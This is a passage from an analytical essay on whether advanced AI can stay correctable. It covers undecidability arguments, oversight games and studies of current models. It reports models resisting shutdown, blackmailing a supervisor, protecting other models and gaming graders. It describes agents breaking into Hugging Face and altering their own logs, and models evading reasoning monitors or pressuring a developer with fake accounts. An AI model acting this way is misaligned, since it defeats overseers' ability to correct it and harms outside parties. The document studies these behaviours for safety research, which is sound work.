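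This argument is appealing, but it depends on how close the AI is to being correctable to begin with. An AI that had learned a slightly wrong idea of empowerment might resist the corrections that would fix that idea, and might try to influence what its principal asks for. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a similar risk, that agents that learn from people can have an incentive to manipulate those people into removing limits on the agent's score.

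Potham and Harms propose to train models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and test whether corrigibility survives as models become more capable. They also want to test whether a model accepts new orders that conflict with old ones, and whether it is only pretending to obey. Their paper reports no results, so the self-reinforcing effect is still a hypothesis.

Even if the design worked perfectly, much would depend on who gave the orders. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, a principal asks for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. They class this as a failure of corrigibility because the AI is pursuing something other than its principal's power to direct it. In another example, the AI fails by giving edible food to a food bank after its principal told it to throw the food away.

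The examples are consistent with the design, but they show what people would have to accept to use it. A dictator with a perfectly corrigible AI could easily correct it. Potham and Harms recommend training and certifying principals, auditing their use of the AI and making them legally responsible for what it does. They also want technical limits on some harmful actions, whatever the principal orders. Those limits would have to come from outside the AI's goal, or corrigibility would no longer be its only goal. Somebody would also have to set the limits and make sure a powerful principal couldn't remove them.

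The other designs have the same problem to a lesser extent. Hudson acknowledges that a corrigible system lets people replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves private interests.

### The price of accepting oversight

Hudson's result refutes, for ideal agents, the claim that power requires freedom from oversight, if that claim means that a powerful system can't also be correctable. The corrigible agent takes the same route as the original agent, equally fast, and differs only in what it does when somebody asks it to stop. If people do stop it, it achieves less of its original goal, but they lose out only if they were wrong to intervene.

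The other designs limit the agent in different ways. Thornley's agent won't spend resources to run for longer, so it gives up whatever it could have gained by doing so. That loss could be very small in ordinary work and large in a task that needs more time. Nayebi's agent needs a person's approval for every action, so it could be no faster than its overseer, however intelligent it is. Both results count against the claim that a correctable optimiser is impossible, but a competitor without these limits could have a real advantage.

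An AI that seeks shutdown comes closest to supporting the claim. It is safe because it stops working when it becomes too powerful, so people would need another design to use that power. Potham and Harms's proposal would refute the claim most completely if it succeeded, because a more capable AI would then be better at keeping its principal in control. There is currently no evidence that the proposal would succeed.

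No one has measured these drawbacks in a highly capable system. The language models in the experiments answered short questions or followed a goal in a prompt, and had little opportunity to resist anyone. The proofs apply to agents that already have the right utility function or pattern of preferences, which developers do not know how to guarantee. A system that had learned to imitate one of these designs while having different goals would seem just as easy to oversee until it had a good chance to escape.

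## Whether control of a more capable system can be guaranteed

A correctable design protects people only if the system actually has that design. This may be hard to check when the system is more capable than the people checking it. Premise 5 is that overseers cannot guarantee control of such a system, and some writers think they can prove this mathematically, starting from a result Alan Turing published in 1936.

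### The halting problem

Some computer programs stop, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. Running a program may not show which kind it is, because a program that is still going after a year could stop the next day. The halting problem is to find a method that always determines, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on a given input.

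Turing proved that no such method exists. If somebody wrote one, called Checker, somebody else could write a program called Contrary that runs Checker on Contrary's own code and then does the opposite of what Checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. Checker would therefore be wrong about Contrary. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no method can solve every case of it.

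Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. One such property is always giving an even answer. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

### A perfect detector of harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied these ideas to AI. They imagined a detector that could examine any program, together with its input, and decide whether running it would harm people. Their proof that nobody can build this detector has four steps:

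1. Take any program T and any input for it.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
3. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Ask the detector about the new program. Its answer reveals whether T stops.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and they conclude that containing one is impossible in principle. A detector that could always tell whether a given program would cause harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Their definition of containment is strict, however, because it requires a control strategy to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and to let it run otherwise.

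### What the theorems do not rule out

People could contain a dangerous machine by never switching it on. This policy fails the strict definition of containment only because it would also stop harmless machines. Similarly, the impossibility proof does not rule out a detector whose only mistakes are to flag harmless machines as dangerous.

| Detector | Lets a harmful program run | Blocks a harmless program | Always gives an answer |
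|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blocks everything | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blocks whatever it cannot prove harmless within an hour | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Perfect detector (impossible) | No | No | Yes |

The detector in the third row would be safe if people had defined harm correctly. It would block the program in the proof unless it could show that T never stops. It would also block some harmless programs, possibly including very useful ones.

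Rice's theorem is about methods that work for every program, but it's still possible to prove things about a particular one. For example, we can prove without testing every number that a program for doubling whole numbers will always give an even answer. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Turing's result, and a related theorem of Kurt Gödel's, that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But unpredictable behaviour can still stay within known limits. Nobody can predict every move the chess program Stockfish will make, but its programmers can make sure all its moves are legal.

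Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) turn this reply into advice for designers in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no method can check an arbitrary AI, but recommend building systems from parts with proven properties, joined in ways that preserve those properties, and making sure every calculation finishes.

An ordinary neural network meets the last condition, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations on each input and then stops. In principle, someone could check its output for every possible input. But a message of only 40 characters takes up 320 bits, so there are 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶, possible inputs of that size, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

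Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A separate program, the judge, checks each output before it is released and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. The judge checks only what the network has already produced, so nobody has to predict what the network will do. However capable the network is, the combined system can't release an output that the judge would reject. The filter takes extra computing time, and the default may be less useful than the output it replaces.

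Nayebi, whose design ranks deference above the task, used a construction much like that of Alfonseca and colleagues to prove that no method can decide, for every agent in every environment, whether the agent will ever break his conditions for corrigibility. He also proved that a randomised method can efficiently check a limited number of steps without revealing the developer's model or its users' data. He suggests that such checks could cover the thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) that safety testers typically examine now.

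An agent that is safe for 1,000 steps might misbehave at step 1,001, but people could stop it after 1,000 and check again. Random trials also can't show that an agent will never misbehave. If it behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, people can be about 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 trials.

Nayebi doubts that people will restrict themselves to systems that are easy to verify. He expects them to accept probable safety instead, and to rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. Alfonseca and colleagues also think that formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should) is too restrictive. They say it works for tasks such as train scheduling, but a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or poverty would need the state of the world as its input. Requiring provable safety would therefore probably limit what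 a system can do. This supports premise 2, that constraints reduce performance, more than it supports the claim that control is impossible.

### Systems that change and systems that supervise

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty. He agrees that someone could, in principle, check one fixed, finite system by going through every case. But that could take impossibly long, as it would for chess, which has finitely many positions but far too many to search. He also cites a 1950 theorem by the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no method can certify safety across all possible finite machines.

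People who run only one machine don't need to certify all possible machines, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that an advanced AI would keep rewriting itself, so they would be running a long series of different machines. Using Rice's theorem, he shows that for some ways of self-modifying, no method can decide for every system whether its next change will preserve its safety. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting safety certificate.

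That conclusion is too strong. A route planner could go on updating its maps forever while a fixed part of its code kept it off toll roads. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply to a system limited to a small set of permitted changes. People could also require an AI to prove that each new version is safe before running it. Both restrictions are ways of keeping control, though he rightly counts them as sacrifices, since the system would have to give up some improvements, including safe ones whose proofs were too difficult.

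Gumbau Mezquita argues that using one AI to supervise another would not guarantee control. A weak supervisor can examine only part of what a system does, and the system could behave perfectly there and badly everywhere else. A supervisor powerful enough to avoid this problem would itself be an advanced AI that nobody could certify. Adding another supervisor to check it would leave the new one uncertified, however many levels people added.

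In arguing against weak supervisors, he assumes they judge a system only by its behaviour on a limited set of inputs. A supervisor that can read the code may be able to do better, as with the program that doubles numbers. In arguing against powerful supervisors, he assumes they rewrite themselves too, but a supervisor could be a fixed program. It could also be much less intelligent than the system it supervises, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. A small, simple program can confirm a proof that no person could have discovered, and people can examine that program thoroughly.

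The argument is more convincing when the supervisor is itself a large learned model, because nobody has a proof that such a supervisor is reliable. Even then, the lack of a proof does not show that the supervisor will fail. Gumbau Mezquita says that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question that no general theorem can answer.

### Harm, the world and learned networks

In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, the harmful part of the program is a clearly labelled routine, but real harm is rarely so easy to identify. A message advising someone to stop taking a medicine could save one reader and kill another, so a judge that saw only the message could not classify it correctly. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty with their filter.

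Developers could train a neural network as the judge, but it would make mistakes. A more powerful filtered system might be better at finding harmful outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. This is the same danger as the thin spike in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, where a strong optimiser ends up at the one place where a nearly correct measure is badly wrong.

A proof about what an AI will do in the world also needs a mathematical description of the world. Nayebi's efficient check takes a description of the agent and its environment as input. For an agent that deals with people, the environment includes those people and how they would respond to it. A proof that a program will never send data over a network does not rule out the program persuading someone at the keyboard to send the data instead.

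The third difficulty is that developers train large models without designing their inner workings, so they can't assemble them from proven parts. They can add simple guarantees. For example, Melo and colleagues describe an image classifier whose final step forces its reported probability to lie between 0 and 1. That guarantee holds whatever the network has learned, but it doesn't make the probability correct. Guaranteeing that a model is honest would require a mathematical definition of honesty and a proof that a network with billions of parameters meets it.

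### How often weaker overseers succeed

Without a proof, people have to test how well oversight works. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as research on methods that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports encouraging early results. People who chatted with an unreliable language model while working on difficult questions did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help. But the model was assisting them, and an overseer may have to deal with a system that is trying to win.

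Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied that situation with games between two kinds of player. The Guard tries to maintain oversight and the Houdini tries to defeat it. They had many language models play both roles, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and they predict the Guard's chance of winning as

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

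where E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give each player a 50 percent chance, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes on their answers.

In some games, extra ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. The table shows whether it did in each of the four games, and the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's.

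| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Helps both, and Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side after two models argue | Helps Guards only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has hidden in a program | Helps both, and Houdinis more | 10.0% |
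| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Helps Guards only | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a Guard that guessed would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a stronger one still. Suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage in some game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that the final Houdini is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. If the Guard supervises that Houdini directly, the chance of success is 50 percent. With one model in between, the chance is 76 percent at each step and 58 percent overall, because both steps have to succeed. With three models in between, the overall chance falls to 52 percent, because each additional step is another opportunity for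 failure.

The percentages are rough because Engels and colleagues calculated them from lines fitted to the results. The models were also following instructions to play a role, and they date from early 2025 or before. The hidden faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, and more capable Houdinis were better at producing faults that worked but no better at disguising them. Real overseers may have advantages that the games leave out, such as limiting what a system can access, but a real system might also have many chances to escape.

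*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still cites this work for its finding that success depends on the gap in capability. It also cites research on AI control, the design of safeguards meant to work even while a system is actively trying to defeat them. The games give that approach some support because they show that the outcome depends on the design of the contest as well as the ability of the players. Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight that favour the Guard from the start and in which extra ability helps the Guard most.

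### Whether overseers have to understand the system

Rudnick (2019) argues in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* that no experiment is needed to show that people can't control a superintelligence. Anyone who can limit one must be at least as intelligent as it is, he claims, and by definition people aren't. He considers the counterexample of a fungus that is less intelligent than an ant but takes over the ant's muscles and makes it climb to a place where the fungus can spread. He answers that his premise is only about superintelligences, so an example about ants can't refute it. This protects the premise from counterexamples but gives no reason to believe it. A locked door can hold a genius, so he still needs to show why people couldn't hold a superintelligence.

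*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes a more careful argument that political institutions depend on those who govern and those they govern having roughly similar understanding. Its main example is a superintelligence with a limited official role, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Rost compares it with a central bank, whose experts know more about monetary policy than most legislators do. The legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. Even if the bank explains its reasoning badly, they can judge it by inflation and replace its leaders.

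Rost expects all of these checks to weaken together when applied to a superintelligence, because each depends on people being able to judge the system's performance for themselves. This matters for the usual engineering approach of combining several imperfect safeguards. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, adopts this approach and calls it "defence in depth". It combines assessing risks, building systems to be trustworthy, and monitoring them after release. Three safeguards that each miss a tenth of failures let only one failure in 1,000 through if they miss them independently, but one in ten if they all miss the same ones.

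Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw it. Some American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely offenders are to reoffend. Its maker treated its workings as a trade secret, but an expert could have understood them. Better tools for examining AI systems could solve that kind of problem, but they might not help with a superintelligence whose reasoning was beyond any human mind.

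Overseers don't always need to follow a system's reasoning, however. Airline passengers who can't fly a plane can still tell when it has landed in the wrong city. Rost thinks judging a system by its results is the most promising way to justify its authority, but warns that a much more capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it. People might also be unable to tell what would have happened without the system. This is a serious problem in economic policy, where results are slow and have many causes, but a much smaller one in mathematics, where a simple program can check a proof.

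Rost considers the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail a test based on democratic theory, and replies that the test isn't rigged because existing institutions get mixed results on it. That is fair, but the test is for whether a system could legitimately govern people, which is a much higher standard than whether people could stop it. Rost tentatively classes corrigibility among the problems that technical progress might solve.

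### No guarantee and no control

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy thinks they can at most make it safer, which isn't enough when a failure could end humanity. He deliberately considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

Part of Yampolskiy's argument is that control and safety conflict. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes the order literally stops in the middle of the motorway, and a more sensible one pulls over first. A car that tries to work out what the passenger wants might drive to the next rest stop, in case they need a toilet. A car that decides everything for itself takes them to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do them good. Yampolskiy concludes that people can either keep control and risk foolish or malicious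 orders, or hand control to the machine. The conflict is real, but there are options in between, such as letting the car choose the route while the passenger keeps the ability to stop it.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes another of his arguments, from a podcast interview. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says people would have to create the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keep it that way for a century or more while it modified itself and malicious people interfered with it. They would get no second chance if they failed.

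Comparing lasting control to perpetual motion is misleading, because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion and no known law rules out lasting control. Software needs to be free of bugs only if any bug could be fatal. But Yampolskiy is right that small risks add up. Engels and colleagues calculate that if the chance of permanently losing control is p in each period, the chance of still having control after n periods is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 percent a year, that chance falls to about half after 69 years.

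This assumes that the risk stays the same. If it started at 1 percent and halved every year, the chance of never losing control would be about 98 percent, even though control would not be guaranteed in any year. Keeping control depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the systems they have to contain, which can't be determined from the undecidability theorems.

Koçak and colleagues contrast Yampolskiy with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects AI to develop gradually and countermeasures to keep up with it. For example, he expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative messages the way spam filters block junk mail. They agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

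Yampolskiy also quotes an argument that proving one AI safe would not protect the world from others, because somebody could copy the safe system, remove its safeguards and distribute the result. The argument is correct, and preventing this would take security measures and laws rather than a better proof about the original.

Societies already accept dangerous technologies without a guarantee. Engels and colleagues cite American standards that require a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft, and a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors. People can reasonably say they control a machine that meets such a standard. Nobody has shown that overseers could come close to this with a system much more capable than themselves. In the oversight games, even in the best case, they failed about half the time.

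## How current systems respond to correction

Researchers can test whether a large learned model stops when people tell it to, but nobody can prove that it will. Most recent models stop most of the time. The exceptions give some clues about the models' goals.

### Thousands of orders to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to turn almost any recording of an AI agent at work into a test of whether a model will stop. Its co-authors include Elliott Thornley, whose theorem predicts that many agents would interfere with their shutdown button.

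The researchers cut a recording at some point, insert a request to stop, and ask the model what it will do next. The model can stop, or first check the request's digital signature, which confirms that it came from the trusted operator. It can also postpone, refuse, or ignore the request and carry on working, all of which count as failures to comply.

The recordings came from three settings, with 50 jobs from each. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in real software. In Terminal-Bench 2, they carry out tasks by typing commands. SWE-chat contains sessions in which developers used an agent for their own work. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models with six requests at ten points in each job, for a total of 63,000 tests (7 × 150 × 6 × 10).

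Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. Three models accounted for most of the failures. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were at most 0.3 percent in every setting.

Before adding signatures, the researchers ran a smaller version of the test in which the request was plain text and the model could not check who sent it. They also planted requests to stop in files and query results that the agent read while working. Nobody with authority had sent these, so stopping was a mistake. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

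| Model | Failed to obey a signed request | Failed to obey an unsigned request | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

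When requests to stop aren't signed, an outsider can easily stop a model that obeys nearly all of them, so the model isn't really under its owner's control. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests. Fable 5 stopped for only one, but it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests. Some of the failures in the middle column reflect caution about who is giving the order, so we can't treat them all as resistance to oversight.

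The signature check added one step and removed much, but not all, of this conflict. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the failures, around 180 cases in 21,000 tests, came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

The wording of the request also made a large difference. Qwen failed to obey 18.2 percent of the simplest requests ("Stop now, please") on SWE-chat, but a notice that the task had been cancelled had the lowest failure rate in all three settings. Among unsigned requests, models most often failed to obey a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget and must stop. On Terminal-Bench, they failed to obey it 31.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.1 percent for an emergency halt from a human overseer. Kimi responded to one budget warning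 with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

These tests measure whether a model stops when asked, which is only part of oversight. An operator who controls the computer can end the program even if the model does not comply. But an agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request would get a perfect score, because the tests begin when the request arrives. The tests also cover only software work, and only goals stated in the agent's instructions.

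### Survival, unfinished work or confusion

A second AI model sorted the failures by the reason that each agent gave. The table shows the percentage of failures with each reason.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| The request looked suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task came first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work was nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
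| Agreed to stop but chose "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Took the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

Some of these failures look like plain mistakes. In nearly a fifth of the failures on SWE-chat, the agent accepted the order and then picked the wrong option. On Terminal-Bench, most of the agents that doubted the order were Qwen, and few of the doubters used the signature check that would have shown whether it was genuine. Other agents understood the order but put the task first.

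No row lists a wish to keep running, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sorting model had no category for such a wish and would have put it under "other". An agent's stated reason may also differ from what caused its behaviour, and more than half of the failures on SWE-bench came with no stated reason.

Experiments that vary the situation can better distinguish between the explanations. A model whose goal was its own survival would resist shutdown whether or not it had work left. If its goal was only to finish a task, it would resist only while the task was unfinished. If it had misunderstood its instructions, it would comply once somebody clarified them.

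The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), and Thorstad describes it in detail. Thirteen leading models solved a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned them that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

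The researchers had not yet told the models to accept shutdown. When they added that instruction, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when they explained that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, and to 2 percent when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

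Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, replied to early results of this experiment in 2025. They made the instructions even clearer by telling three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to ask for the next problem. According to Thorstad, this eliminated the resistance. The models also complied when told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is when a wish to survive ought to be strongest. In another test, the order to shut down came only after the models had finished the maths problems, and they obeyed it every time.

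These results are strong evidence against a strong survival instinct in those models. The best explanation is that the models were trying to finish the task and didn't know which of two instructions took priority. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which nobody would have been harmed, and that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. The last point is true only of the trials that included an instruction to accept shutdown. Without that instruction, the three most capable models resisted nearly every time.

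Premise 4 does not require a survival instinct, so the models' lack of one does not refute it. A model that gets round a shutdown script to finish its maths problems is behaving much like Russell's coffee-fetching robot. The DeepMind result shows that a clear instruction about what to put first outweighed the incentive to finish the task.

That is good news if the goal comes from the instructions, because whoever writes the goal can also write "stop when asked". That instruction might not work for a goal the model acquired in training, since the prompt didn't create the goal and changing the prompt might not remove it. Neither Schlatter and colleagues nor Biyani and colleagues tested such goals.

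Some results are harder to explain by unfinished work. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) that Thorstad also describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail in a variant that gave them no goal. The scenario included a secret and a deadline, so a model trained on many thrillers could easily predict that blackmail was supposed to come next. Even if that explains the behaviour, a system that responds to a planned shutdown with blackmail does not accept correction.

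Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. Protecting another system doesn't obviously help a model finish its own task. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying patterns in human writing, in which people often protect loved ones and even strangers, or that they might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If the first suggestion is right, some resistance has little to do with optimisation. It would come from the human concepts that Carlsmith considers a reason for optimism, which include loyalty as well as honesty.

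### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model's rewards come from a grader, usually an automatic one. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behaviour until the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader when the grader's preferences conflict with the developer's. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed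 only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The more the copies' behaviour differed, the more it depended on their beliefs about the grader.

The team applied this to versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, without any safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
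|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On average across 14 programming tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers as training went on. These preferences concerned harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set users' preferences against developers' and left the grader out, the results changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more suggestible. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

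OpenAI never released these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. Still, the result is the clearest evidence so far that ordinary training for capability can move a model's objective away from what its developers intended and towards the approval of whatever is grading it.

A model like this would probably be very easy to correct while it believed that a grader was watching and rewarded obedience. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed that honesty was rewarded. The danger arises when there is no grader, or when the model can fool it. Højmark and colleagues point out that training the model against its bad behaviour, the usual remedy, may only update its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The training cannot penalise a model that correctly guesses what the grader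 rewards.

### What the agents wanted in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

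Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they could not pass honestly. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In their written reasoning, the agents identified the attack as outside the scope of their task.

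The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. They had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had found the answers and disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included this check. The agents therefore went to great trouble to satisfy the grader they believed they faced, rather than the real one, which is the pattern that Højmark and colleagues measured in the laboratory.

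The incident fits premise 4 fairly well. A passing score is a modest goal, and no one gave the agents a reason to value access to other companies' computers. They sought that access because it seemed useful. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7 percent of the records it evaluated. The agents did this because they expected the scorer to read the records. People also use these records to find out what an agent has done, so an attempt to fool the scorer would also have weakened human oversight.

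Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments meant to produce information for the others. A simple optimiser that cared only about its own score would have left those experiments to other agents. The agents may have learned to cooperate from human writing, or they may have had a broader idea of success than one score on one task. METR's evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

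The investigation was limited to six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove information from the published version, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long records and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material.

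OpenAI then tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. If the test is a good guide to real behaviour, which depends on how GPT-6 Astra interpreted the test, OpenAI fixed a serious fault within months.

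### Tests that a model can recognise

Tests of AI models can mislead if the models can tell they are being tested, just as a driver who slows down for speed cameras will have a spotless record at every camera. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), adds that in some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

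Passing tests is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that developers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is bad, meaning it resists shutdown one time in five when it believes the situation is real. They run 100 tests and it never resists. If a bad model can't recognise tests, it would pass all 100 with a probability of 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion, so the developers can practically rule out that the model is bad. But if a bad model recognises 99 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, it would resist in only 0.2 percent of tests and pass all 100 with a probability of 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82 percent. The 100 perfect results would then lower the chance that the model is bad only from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

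More tests of the same kind would not help much, so researchers try to make tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each recording was to come from a test. Their estimates averaged about 95 percent or more for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench recordings that included the shutdown request. For SWE-chat recordings, the average rose from 43 percent before the request to 79 percent with it. The judges gave genuine use a similar score, 81 percent, so SWE-chat is probably the most trustworthy of the three settings. However, these estimates don't show whether the tested models themselves believed they were being tested.

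Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models with documents for a similar reason. When the instructions simply stated what a grader preferred, some models recognised that this was a trap. One gave the right answer, but explained that it should choose the user's preference because graders would reward that, which was the motive the test was supposed to detect.

A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse. In the maths experiment, Gemini often considered in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. A model that believes this may resist shutdown because it thinks it is meant to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet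 access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Test results can therefore overstate a danger as well as hide one, and a model that is used to simulations may do real damage because it believes its actions have no real consequences.

During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being in a test, and the test results are consistent with both.

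### Safe because it is limited

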